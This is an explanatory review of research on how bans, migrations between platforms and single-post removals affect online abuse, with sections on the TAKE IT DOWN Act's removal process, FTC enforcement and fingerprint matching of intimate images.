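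Famous people lost a larger share of their attention after a ban than obscure people did. A year before the ban, the most famous third averaged about 13,000 Wikipedia views a day, and the rest averaged 100. Twelve months after a ban, the top third retained 59 per cent less of their Google attention than the others did. If a lesser-known person kept 80 of every 100 searches, a famous one would have kept about 33. The paper's introduction describes the effect on famous people as "lower", which could be misread as a smaller loss. A temporary peak in fame is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers picked the top third by their attention twelve months before the ban and measured the change from three months before it.

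People banned for misinformation lost more attention than other banned people, by about 60 per cent on Google and 49 per cent on Wikipedia. These estimates come from only 23 bans, and the interval for Google runs from 8 to 82 per cent.

Temporary bans also reduced attention, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and permanent ones. They consider this their most useful finding for policy, since a platform can defend a temporary ban more easily. But the estimate is very imprecise. If a permanent ban left a person with 40 of every 100 Google searches, the interval for a temporary ban would run from 22 to 94, so temporary bans might work better than permanent ones or hardly work at all.

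If temporary bans work as well as permanent ones, the loss of followers cannot be the whole explanation, because a returning influencer gets the old account back. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a suspension may deter people from breaking the rules again, which would make them less conspicuous even if they kept their followers.

### Searches as a measure of influence

Searches for a person can fall without his influence falling. Opponents, journalists and people who have just heard about a scandal all search for Alex Jones, while devoted listeners can go straight to his website, Infowars. A ban could therefore halve the searches by ending the daily controversies that prompt them, without Jones losing any committed followers.

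Horta Ribeiro and colleagues defend using searches to measure a banned person's audience because searches, unlike likes, posts and comments, are not tied to one platform. If every follower moved to Gab or Rumble, two sites that advertise looser rules, a count made on Twitter would make the audience seem to have disappeared.

This is a good reason to prefer searches as a measure of public attention, but a fall in searches does not show that committed followers lose interest. The researchers conjecture that bans mainly reduce "spontaneous" attention, from people who come across an influencer without looking for one. This fits the larger fall among famous people, who probably have more casual viewers. But some abuse needs only a small, committed audience. Twitter banned Yiannopoulos after a harassment campaign against the actress Leslie Jones, and searches for him could fall by half while he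 still had enough followers to start another campaign.

The two measures are also less independent than they seem. Google relies on Wikipedia for factual answers and sends it many of its readers, so a fall in one may partly cause a fall in the other. The estimates may not be a lower bound, though the researchers argue that they are, because the scandal behind a ban can also make someone lose a job, a broadcaster or sponsors, which would reduce attention with or without the ban.

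### Removing the leaders of hate organisations

Thomas and Wahedi (2023) worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, and had data on what users viewed as well as what they wrote. In *Disrupting hate*, they studied six operations in which Facebook removed the core members of hate organisations, several hundred accounts at a time. They defined each organisation's audience as the people who, in the previous month, had viewed more than four posts by the removed members or interacted with them directly. They followed a random tenth of each audience, 26,359 people in all, for 44 days. Because the operations took place on different dates, they could compare audiences that had already lost their leaders with audiences that had not.

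After the removals, the average number of hateful posts people viewed per day, as judged by Facebook's own hate speech classifier, fell by nearly 0.5 from 4.9. People also saw less hateful content from everyone else, so the drop was not only due to the leaders' posts disappearing. They wrote slightly fewer hateful comments, but they also commented less overall, so the hateful share of their comments stayed the same.

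The effect depended on how close people had been to the organisation. Those who had seen least of the removed members viewed and wrote less hateful content. The quarter who had seen most of them at first viewed and wrote more, and interacted more with the rest of the audience. Thomas and Wahedi then extended the period to 73 days and added comparison groups of Facebook users with similar habits. Over this longer period, even this quarter viewed and wrote less hateful content than they otherwise would have. Their initial increase is less certain than the average decline, since it did not appear in one of the alternative statistical models.

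The protests after the murder of George Floyd began during the study, and views of hateful content spiked in all six audiences. Comparing the audiences removes this effect only if the protests affected each one about equally. Thomas and Wahedi show that the audiences followed similar trends before the first removal, and they explain that the removal dates depended on when investigators had enough evidence, so Facebook is unlikely to have timed the removals to the audiences' behaviour. But six operations are too few to rule out that one audience reacted more strongly to the protests than another, and outside researchers cannot check this because Meta does not share the individual data. The study covers only Facebook, so it can't show what the leaders' followers saw on other platforms.

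### Twitter after the attack on the Capitol

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, describe a study of the consequences that McCabe and colleagues published in *Nature* that year. McCabe and colleagues followed more than 500,000 Twitter users active between June 2020 and February 2021 and measured the share of their tweets and retweets that linked to sources of misinformation.

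The share fell sharply after the removals. The banned accounts no longer posted links, and their followers had fewer to pass on. Other users who regularly spread false claims left the platform by choice. About 650 people in the panel had shared material from QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, and two weeks later only about 200 still did.

McCabe and colleagues could not reliably say how much of this the removals caused, because the attack and the news coverage of it happened at the same time. Misinformation fell immediately after the 2016 election but stayed high after the 2020 one, while Trump disputed the result. It might have fallen in January 2021 even without the removals, once Congress had certified Joe Biden's victory and the dispute had lost its purpose.

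Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tried to separate the effects of the ban from those of the news by comparing Twitter with Reddit. They surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 election and tracked 1,778 of the respondents' accounts from January 2020 to January 2022. They estimated each user's daily political position from the news sites the user linked to. They matched these users with Reddit users who had behaved similarly before the ban and lived through the same events.

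The Twitter users became more extreme immediately after the ban, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*, then drifted back toward the centre over the next year. The Reddit users became less extreme at once and showed no later trend. This suggests that the changes on Twitter came from something specific to Twitter, though Reddit is an imperfect comparison because people use the two sites differently. Only 1,335 of the accounts were still active in April 2022, and conservatives were less likely to have stayed, so a study of only the remaining users would cover a more liberal group than the one on Twitter before the ban.

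Other accounts may also take over a banned account's audience. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets about COVID vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022. They sorted the users into 25 communities by who retweeted whom, and forecast each community's share of the tweets from its earlier history. After Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021, the community around his account produced a far smaller share than forecast. But from March 2021, two neighbouring communities, one of right-wing influencers and one of right-wing commentators, produced much larger shares than forecast. Their tweets also received more retweets per follower, and all three communities linked to less reliable sources.

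Broniatowski and colleagues don't claim that the ban caused this growth. Vaccines were reaching the public during the same months, and opposition to them could have grown on the American right regardless of what Twitter did. They consider it implausible that such an event would have outweighed any benefit of the ban for nearly two years. But the vaccination campaign lasted about that long, so the objection still has some force.

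Both findings can be true. McCabe and colleagues measured misinformation of all kinds for a few weeks, among people who had been active during the election. Broniatowski and colleagues measured one topic for almost two years. A ban may reduce false claims quickly, while other accounts gradually attract the banned account's audience. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* raises a similar possibility. Some accounts that repeatedly spread false stories about the 2020 election had hundreds of thousands or even millions of followers, but smaller accounts may share enough to keep such stories spreading without them.

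### What a banned speaker has to replace

Banning an account works when the speaker's reach depends on an identity that takes a long time to replace. Casual followers will not search for someone who has disappeared from their feeds, so the speaker has to win them back one at a time. The evidence fits this explanation reasonably well. Famous people lost the most attention, and on Facebook the people least involved with a hate organisation changed their behaviour soonest. Some of the most committed followers will move to another platform with the speaker, but they are usually a minority of the audience.

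A banned speaker cannot easily regain an audience by returning to the same platform in disguise. Thomas and Wahedi point out that members of a banned organisation must change their language and behaviour to avoid detection, which also makes it harder for their old contacts to find them. When Facebook removes all the leaders at once, none of their old accounts remain to direct people to the new ones. A person who is known by name faces the same difficulty. If Alex Jones opens an account that nobody can recognise as his, he can stay on the platform, but his name no longer attracts an audience to the account.

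Someone with no reputation to lose can open another account after a ban. A man who posts a deepfake of a colleague in a group chat, for example, needs only the chat's members to see it, and they don't need to know who he is. A ban also works poorly when the audience follows a subject more than a person, because another account can supply the same material.

Recommendation feeds weaken the effect of a ban even for people who want a large audience. On a network where people mostly see posts from accounts they follow, a new account reaches almost nobody. A feed that selects each post by how likely a viewer is to watch it can show an unknown account's first video to thousands of strangers. Thomas and Wahedi therefore expect their results to apply less well to sites that rely on individual recommendations than to networks where users form a community. None of these studies compares the two kinds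 of site directly. But on a site that relies on recommendations, an operator who advertises a nudifier through many interchangeable accounts would lose little when the platform bans one, and AI makes the replacements cheaper to run.

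## Where banned users go and what it adds up to

Most studies so far measured what happened on the platform that imposed the ban. A ban can look like a success because the abuse has moved to a site the researchers were not watching. Whether a ban reduces abuse overall depends on how many people move, how they behave on the new site, and how many others see what they post.

### What it takes to move

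A community that wants to move has to tell its members where it is going while it can still reach them. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) describes how two subreddits did this. Members of r/The_Donald were already considering other sites in 2017. After Reddit quarantined the forum in June 2019, its moderators built a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it in pinned posts. They had eight months to prepare, and the new site was ready when Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, had only two weeks between its quarantine and its ban in November 2017. One of its core members then set up incels.co, and former members organised the move in group chats on Discord.

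Individuals also have to tell their followers where they are moving. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) found that after the mass suspensions of January 2021, many people told their followers on mainstream platforms that they were joining an alternative one. Someone whose account is removed without notice cannot do this, though friends who still have accounts can do it for them.

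A familiar username helps old contacts recognise a person who has moved, and thedonald.win let people reserve the names they had used on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treated identical names on Reddit and the new site as the same person, which gave them 8,651 matches for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. The matched users made up only about 20 and 13 per cent of the people posting on the new sites, and they had been more active on Reddit than the average member. This matching also doesn't cover Telegram, which grew very rapidly at the time of the mass bans of far-right figures, according to work that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite in their study of banned influencers.

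Casual members are the least likely to follow a community to a new site. A subreddit appears in the feeds and search results of a site people already use, while a separate website has to attract its own visitors. In the 120 days before Reddit acted, 80,002 people posted in r/The_Donald, and in the 120 days after, 38,510 posted on thedonald.win. For r/Incels and its replacement site, the number fell from 18,088 to 2,270.

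Users also take time to move to a new site. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, tracked people from three banned subreddits who joined a successor site while still posting on Reddit. Of these, 84 per cent first posted on the successor site between eight and twelve weeks after Reddit acted.

Banning a forum seems to drive people elsewhere more than hiding it does. Ahmed counted posts and comments in the Voat counterpart of r/CringeAnarchy, which Reddit quarantined in September 2018 and banned in April 2019. The count rose from five in the 90 days before the quarantine to 30 in the 90 days after, and from 369 before the ban to 2,048 after. Activity on Voat had started to rise shortly before the ban, so some members may have expected it.

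### Two forums that moved together

For r/The_Donald and r/Incels, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted one straight line to each daily count before the move and another after it. They left out the 15 days on either side because people were registering under new names. The table gives the values of both lines on the day of the move, and the difference between them estimates the move's immediate effect.

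| Daily count | r/The_Donald → thedonald.win | r/Incels → incels.co |
|---|---|---|
| People posting for the first time | 215 → 137 | 225 → 10 |
| Posts | 26,650 → 12,230 | 4,840 → 2,190 |
| Active users | 7,590 → 2,820 | 960 → 180 |

The paper gives these falls as percentages of the average before the move. The fall in active users for r/Incels, 116 per cent, could exceed 100 per cent because the forum had been growing quickly and by the day of the ban had far more users than its average for the previous four months.

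The fall in newcomers may matter most in the long run, because a community that cannot recruit will shrink as members lose interest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that platforms should ban such communities early, since a community that has had less time to grow takes fewer people with it when it moves.

However, daily posts per active user rose by about a third for r/The_Donald and more than doubled for r/Incels. The bans may have made members angrier and more committed, but the average could also rise if the less active members stayed behind. For example, a forum might have 90 casual members who each write two posts a month and ten enthusiasts who each write 50, for a total of 680 posts, or 6.8 per person. If the casual members give up after a ban and the enthusiasts move to a new site and write 30 posts each, the new site has 300 posts, or 30 per person, even though the enthusiasts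 post less than before.

Judging by the matched users, this is mostly what happened. On Reddit they had written 127 posts each in r/The_Donald over 120 days, compared with an average of 37 for all its members. In r/Incels they had written 320 each, compared with an average of 20. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 43 per cent less on thedonald.win and 31 per cent less on incels.co.

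The most active 25% of matched users cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the least active 25% roughly doubled theirs or more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as reassurance that the move did not provoke a hard core of users. But some of the pattern is probably regression to the mean, since people selected for being very active tend to post less later, and those selected for being inactive tend to post more.

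The researchers looked at posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as leftists or feminism, and counted those that scored above 0.8 for severe toxicity on Perspective. Among posts by r/The_Donald members, the toxic share jumped by 42 per cent of its earlier average and then slowly declined. Matched users also became more toxic, by about 32 per cent, so the rise was not just the result of milder members staying behind. The rise remained when the researchers left out the weeks after the murder of George Floyd. They found no significant change in toxicity among r/Incels members. Both communities had escaped Reddit's moderators, so the loss of moderation alone cannot explain the difference.

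If the rise in toxicity applied to every post on thedonald.win, the daily number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about a third (0.46 × 1.42 ≈ 0.65), because posting fell by more than toxicity rose.

### Moves that replaced more of what was lost

Other studies found that people who moved to other platforms made up for much more of the loss. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) began with 322,397 people who had posted on Gab between 2016 and 2018. They looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same names, and used a classifier to discard pairs that probably belonged to different people. Most of the people they matched seem to have joined Gab only after being suspended, and they posted more often each day on Gab than they had before their suspension. Former Reddit users also became more toxic. Among former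 Twitter users, about 60 per cent became slightly less toxic and about 20 per cent became much more toxic.

The former Twitter users, however, averaged only 167 followers on Gab, about 2 per cent of the 7,764 they had averaged on Twitter. The increases in posting and toxicity are hard to generalise, because a sample drawn from Gab users leaves out everyone who gave up after a suspension.

*The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a Twitter clone popular with the American far right. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53 per cent of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10 per cent of the others. But 69 per cent of the others were active on Twitter, so the banned users seem to have carried their old habits to Gettr. They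 also stayed longer. When the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022 and publicly quit ten days later, many users left with him, but banned users who had joined the previous summer did not leave any faster than before.

The banned users on Gettr were not significantly more toxic than those who could still use Twitter, and neither group became meaningfully more toxic over time. The people who used both platforms were more toxic on Twitter, especially when they quoted accounts they rarely endorsed. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that Twitter appealed to them partly because they could attack political opponents there, while Gettr had few. The finding may not hold for ordinary members, because both groups had verified accounts, which often belong to public figures with reputations to protect. Unverified Gettr users wrote more toxic posts than either group.

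A community's character may also affect how many of its members leave a platform after a ban. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared r/FatPeopleHate with r/GreatAwakening, a forum for QAnon believers that Reddit banned in September 2018. Many members of both went to Voat. Monti and colleagues counted how many more people joined the matching Voat communities in the six months after each ban than the earlier trend predicted, and used accounts with the same name on both sites to estimate how many had also left Reddit. By this estimate, 32 per cent of r/GreatAwakening's members abandoned Reddit for Voat, against 4 per cent of r/FatPeopleHate's.

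QAnon believers who moved from Reddit to Voat were almost as active there as before, while other migrants posted less. The toxic share of comments rose from 21 to 30 per cent among migrants from r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum, and from 29 to 36 per cent among those from r/FatPeopleHate. About 17 per cent of the pairs of r/GreatAwakening users who had commented on the same post on Reddit did so again on Voat, far more than chance would produce. The figure for r/FatPeopleHate was 9 per cent, which chance could explain.

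Monti and colleagues attribute the difference to the sense of belonging that a shared conspiracy theory creates. But Voat had also changed between the two bans. Ahmed counted 180 posts and comments in the matching Voat community in the 90 days before the r/FatPeopleHate ban, and 3,727 before the r/GreatAwakening ban. QAnon believers had a working community to join, so moving required less effort and loyalty. The 32 per cent may also be too high, since it assumes that all the extra new accounts belonged to former Reddit members, and one person could open several.

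Talk about moving was again a poor measure of migration. After the r/GreatAwakening ban, activity in the matching community rose almost tenfold, to 36,051 posts and comments. The share about moving rose from 0.11 to 0.43 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

The least effective ban in this literature targeted a site that was already on the fringe. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, and the site was offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of Americans who had agreed to let Nielsen track what they visited, so the data included people who read without posting. The study compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites. The chance that a Parler user visited one of the other sites on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage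 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Overall visits to fringe sites, including Parler, did not fall significantly.

Parler's users could find similar material and company on Gab, Rumble or Telegram, so they lost less than members of r/The_Donald did when they left Reddit. The study is limited because it records only whether people visited a site on a given day, not how much they saw there, and because it covers a period of unusual political unrest.

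Followers of a banned person may also look elsewhere without leaving the original platform. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, analysed the web browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users. After Twitter banned Trump, page views on 28 alternative sites rose by about 6 per cent and then gradually fell. Twitter use did not change at first and later declined slightly, and people who began using alternative sites more did not generally use Twitter less. The move to alternative social networks was concentrated among readers of right-wing news. Some may have been Parler users looking for a replacement, because Amazon closed that site three days after Twitter's ban.

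### Effects on the old site and the new one

People who use both sites can bring habits from the new one back to the old one. Russo and colleagues studied this spillover with former members of r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender women that Reddit closed in 2020. They found 1,478 people who posted under the same name on Reddit and on a successor site. They matched each one with a former member who had behaved similarly before the ban but posted only on Reddit, then compared how the two groups changed over 18 weeks.

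Toxicity on Reddit rose in both groups, but more among those who used both sites. The extra increase was 23 per cent for r/The_Donald, 41 per cent for r/GenderCritical and 20 per cent for r/Incels, though a further test found no lasting difference in toxicity for r/Incels. People who wrote a larger share of their posts on the successor site were also more toxic on Reddit. Former members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels who used both sites spent more of their time in subreddits resembling the banned one. Those from r/GenderCritical did not, perhaps because Reddit had closed many related forums at the same time.

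It is less clear that the successor sites caused this. The gap widened faster from about the eighth week, when most people were starting to post there, as one would expect if the new site influenced them. But people who were already becoming more hostile may have been more likely to join. The statistical model controls for constant differences between people, such as long-held beliefs, but not for changes already under way. For r/The_Donald, the protests over George Floyd's murder, which began about 13 weeks after Reddit restricted the forum, may also have affected the two groups differently.

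The effect on Reddit as a whole was probably small. About one in twelve of the r/The_Donald members in the comparison used both sites. If they posted as much as the other members, a 23 per cent rise among them would raise the average for all former members by about 2 per cent.

Bans can do more damage to the site that banned users move to, especially if it is small. Reddit's r/funny had more than 250,000 active users in an average month, while the equivalent community on Voat attracted about 43,000 in total, so even a small fraction of Reddit's users could outnumber the people already there. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* examines six general-interest Voat communities, whose average toxicity doubled by 2018 while the matching subreddits hardly changed. Newcomers made up 60 to 80 per cent of active users in most periods, but only 2 to 6 per cent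 of them became as well connected as the leading tenth of existing users. They mostly replied to one another, and they changed the tone of the communities through their numbers, without taking over leading positions.

This evidence is descriptive. The data do not show which newcomers came from Reddit. Toxicity did not start rising in all six communities at the same time, and the increases did not coincide with a particular ban. Voat's loose rules might have attracted hostile people even without Reddit's bans. The technology community stayed about as civil as its counterpart on Reddit, perhaps because its members had a subject to discuss.

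The rules of the receiving site also matter. Parler adopted stricter rules before it returned to Apple's app store. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that existing users' posts then became less toxic but linked to more questionable sources. Some Parler users moved again, to sites such as Rumble, Gab and Telegram.

### Adding up the harm

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues end their study of r/The_Donald and r/Incels with a question they could not answer: whether it would be an improvement if posting fell by half and each user became 10 per cent more toxic. The number of abusive posts would fall to about 55 per cent of its earlier level. The harm would also depend on how many people saw them. A rough measure is

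$$H = \sum_{s} U_s \times P_s \times a_s \times V_s$$

where, for each site $s$, $U_s$ is the number of users from the banned group, $P_s$ the posts each of them writes, $a_s$ the share of those posts that is abusive, and $V_s$ the average number of people who see each post. $H$ is then the number of times anyone sees an abusive post by a member of the group, added over the old site and every new one. A study that follows only the old site misses part of the sum, and one that reports only the abusive share misses three of the four factors.

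No study has measured all four factors on both sides of a move, so a worked example needs assumptions. Take a group that causes 1,000 units of harm before the ban, and use the results that Cima and colleagues reported for Reddit's 2020 ban, after which 15.6 per cent of regular members stopped posting there and toxicity among the rest fell by 6.6 per cent. The assumptions are:

1. Every member caused the same amount of harm before the ban.
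2. Everyone who stopped posting on Reddit moved to a new site, and nobody gave up.
3. The ban caused both changes, and a 6.6 per cent lower toxicity score means 6.6 per cent less abuse.
4. Those who stayed on Reddit kept the same number of posts and the same audience, and did not post on the new site.
5. Those who moved posted as often as before, but twice as much of what they wrote was abusive.

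The people who stayed then cause 1,000 × 0.844 × 0.934 = 788 units of harm. Those who moved caused 156 before the ban and are now twice as toxic. If they reach a fifth of their former audience, they cause 156 × 2 × 0.2 = 62 units, and the total is about 850, so the ban has reduced harm by 15 per cent. If they keep their full audience, they cause 312 units, and the total is about 1,100, so the ban has increased harm by a tenth. A study of Reddit alone would find a reduction of 21 per cent in either case.

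The result depends on one number, $k$, which is the change in posts per person, times the change in the abusive share, times the change in audience. The ban breaks even when those who moved make up exactly the 212 units saved on Reddit, which happens when $k$ is 212 / 156, or about 1.36. More generally, if a share $m$ of the harm moves and the harm caused by everyone else falls by a fraction $r$, the break-even value is

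$$k^{*} = 1 + \frac{r(1-m)}{m}$$

As more of a community moves, this gets closer to 1, because fewer people remain on the old site whose improvement can offset the harm elsewhere.

The assumptions err in different directions. The later comparison with unaffected Reddit users put the ban's effect at about 14 per cent of members leaving and a 4.1 per cent fall in toxicity, which lowers the break-even value to about 1.25. The second assumption makes the ban look worse than it was, since some people who left Reddit probably did not move to another site. The first is also doubtful, because the leavers had generally been more toxic than those who stayed. If the leavers had caused a quarter of the harm, the total would be about 800 with a fifth of the audience and 1,200 with all of it, so both the possible gain and the possible loss would be larger.

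Studies of actual moves between platforms give some idea of $k$. The typical matched user from r/The_Donald wrote 0.57 times as many posts on the new site, and the toxic share of posts was 1.32 times as high. These multiply to 0.75, which is well below the break-even value of 1.36 even if the audience did not shrink. The people who moved from Twitter to Gab had 2 per cent of their former followers, so if followers are a fair measure of audience, they would have had to produce more than 60 times as much abuse to break even.

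r/GreatAwakening is closer to the line. Those who left Reddit posted about as much on Voat as before, and the toxic share among migrants rose by a factor of 1.43. About 42 per cent of members left Reddit, which under the same assumptions puts break-even at only 1.09. The ban therefore reduced harm only if their audience on Voat was less than about three-quarters of what it had been on Reddit. The real threshold was probably lower, since Monti and colleagues' estimates imply that another 41 per cent of members posted on both sites, and their posts on Voat add to the total.

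The sum leaves out abuse by people already on the new site who pick up the newcomers' habits, as may have happened on Voat. It also treats every view as equally harmful, though an insult that an opponent reads on Twitter probably hurts more than the same insult on Gettr, where nearly everyone agrees with it. But a small audience does not protect the target of a harassment campaign.

### When moving reduces harm

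With those exceptions, a ban that makes people move reduces harm when the new site is smaller than the old one or harder to reach. The measured increases in posting and toxicity are mostly modest, and a large loss of audience outweighs them. People who moved from Reddit and Twitter to small separate sites generally lost much of their audience. Parler's users did not, because other fringe sites offered much the same thing, and r/GreatAwakening's members could join an existing QAnon community on Voat.

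A small site can also grow, and how easily people find it may depend on companies other than the one that imposed the ban, such as search engines. If a search for a deepfake forum that has shut down leads straight to its replacement, a visitor is delayed by only a few minutes.

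## Removing single images and posts

Most moderation removes a single post or picture and leaves the poster's account and audience in place. Someone who made the picture with AI can make another within minutes.

How much such removals achieve depends on how quickly new pictures arrive and how long each one stays up. If abusers post $\lambda$ pictures a day and each stays up for $W$ days, the number on view settles at

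$$N = \lambda W$$

If a man posts three fakes of a woman every day and the platform deletes each one after two days, six are online at any time. If the platform deletes them after one day, three are online. If he uses a nudifier to post 30 a day, 60 are online with the same two-day delay. Faster removal shortens $W$, the time each fake stays up, while a ban that holds lowers $\lambda$, the rate at which he posts. A platform can eventually catch up with a former partner who leaks real photographs because he has a limited supply of them, but a generator has no such limit.

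Removal can also lower $\lambda$ if it changes how the poster behaves. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.8 million cases from 2021 to 2025 in which Reddit moderators publicly explained a removal to the user. It classed users as self-censoring if their posting fell unusually far afterwards, resistant if moderators kept acting against an unusually high share of their posts, and compliant if neither happened. Most users had no further posts removed. Removals by bots produced the most compliance and the least self-censorship, while notices from a shared moderator-team account produced the most self-censorship.

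This is encouraging for automated removal, but the cases include formatting mistakes as well as harmful posts, and a user who has learned to evade the filter also counts as compliant. Someone who opens an account to post one deepfake also has no reason to learn a forum's rules, unlike a Reddit user who wants to keep posting there.

### Notice and removal under the Take It Down Act

Since 2026 American law has required platforms to delete sexual deepfakes when the victim asks. US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties. The process has five steps:

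1. The person in the picture, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a written request. It needs a signature, enough information to find the picture, contact details, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. She does not need an account on the platform.
2. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the picture.
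3. Within the same 48 hours it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, which she does not have to report separately.
4. If the platform fails to act, she can complain to the FTC through a dedicated website. One complaint can cover up to five images, according to the FTC, if they are all on the same platform. The agency cannot remove the pictures itself.
5. The FTC can take the platform to court, where it risks civil penalties of up to 53,088 dollars per violation, by the FTC's own figure.

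The 48-hour clock starts only when the victim or her representative asks for removal. A stranger can report a deepfake under the platform's own rules, but that does not start the clock. The victim therefore has to know that the picture exists and where it is. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages, where victims cannot see them.

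The law covers websites and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for material that users post or regularly publish or host intimate images without consent, whoever supplies them. It exempts email and broadband providers. It also exempts sites that mainly show material they have chosen themselves, unless those sites regularly publish or host such images. It is less clear whether the law covers search engines, since they do not mainly provide a forum. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* argues that the requirements are vague enough for companies to do the minimum needed to avoid the FTC.

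The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law about nudity and explicit sexual conduct. A fake that puts a woman in a bikini may fall outside that definition. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reports that users of Grok on X asked for revealing outfits more often than for nudity.

The 48-hour limit helps most with pictures that draw viewers slowly. Suppose a post will get 1,000 views in all, and half of the remaining views come each day. If the victim finds it after one day and the platform takes the full two days to act, the post will have had 875 views, and removing it prevents only the other 125. A picture on a website that people reach by searching for her name may gather views evenly for years, and removing it in the first week would prevent nearly all of them.

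As Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro explain, the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce their users' exposure to illegal material, so platforms have obligations even before a victim makes a request.

### Enforcement so far

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Apple, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) began enforcing the rules and opened its complaints site. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifiers, because they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The FTC told the companies that the letters were not formal findings of a violation. It did not name the recipients (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether those sites have changed.

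These letters are not well suited to the problem. A nudifier does most of its damage by making pictures for customers, who then share them elsewhere. The Act's removal rules apply to pictures on the nudifier's own site, so an operator could comply by adding a removal request form and keep selling the service. The letters may still have some effect if they frighten operators or the companies that supply them.

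On 23 September 2026, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*). It does not appear to have sued any platform under the removal rules by early December.

Prosecutors have made more use of the criminal part of the Act. Publishing intimate images carries up to two years in prison if they show adults and up to three if they show minors. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Court Watch on three successful federal prosecutions. Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would reach isolated cases, such as a man who makes one fake of a former girlfriend. Making the picture is not an offence under the Act unless he publishes it or threatens to.

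In June 2026 the government used the criminal part of the Act against a whole site, the first time it had seized a domain under that law. Federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of politicians, journalists, entertainers and other women, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who passed evidence to France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The seizure removed more pictures in a day than victims could have reported one by one, and the arrest made it harder for the site to return under another address.

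The effect on deepfake communities seems small so far. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity on the forums they studied did not fall when the Act passed, though the platforms' duties had not yet taken effect.

### Matching copies by fingerprint

A platform that has deleted a picture can block later uploads by matching its fingerprint, or hash, a short string of digits calculated from the picture. StopNCII, a free service run by the British Revenge Porn Helpline, lets adults choose an intimate image on their own phone or computer. The service calculates the fingerprint and, according to the FTC, sends only that to participating platforms, which compare it with what people try to post. The American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of minors.

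To make a simple fingerprint, a program shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It then compares each square with the one to its right, writing 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it is not. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the fingerprint has 64 digits. Platforms apply the same principle with longer fingerprints and more elaborate comparisons.

The program compares two pictures by counting the positions where their fingerprints differ. Saving a picture at lower quality, resizing it or brightening it slightly leaves most of the squares in the same order of brightness, so perhaps three or four digits change. Two unrelated pictures differ in about half of the digits, or 32. A platform might treat two pictures as the same if ten or fewer digits differ. If each digit had an even chance of matching in unrelated pictures, a false match would happen about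 once in 100 million comparisons. A platform that checked every upload against a million stored fingerprints would then wrongly block about one upload in a hundred, so real systems need longer fingerprints. An abuser can defeat the match with a heavy crop or a large overlay, which changes too many squares.

Fingerprint matching misses a newly generated picture of the same woman. Her face may be nearly identical in both fakes, but the pose, lighting and background are different, so the squares of the grid are different too. The new fake's fingerprint differs from the old one's about as much as an unrelated picture's would. Each fake needs its own fingerprint, and she can make one only from a picture she has. Matching therefore works much better for leaked photographs, which people repost for years, than for deepfakes made to order.

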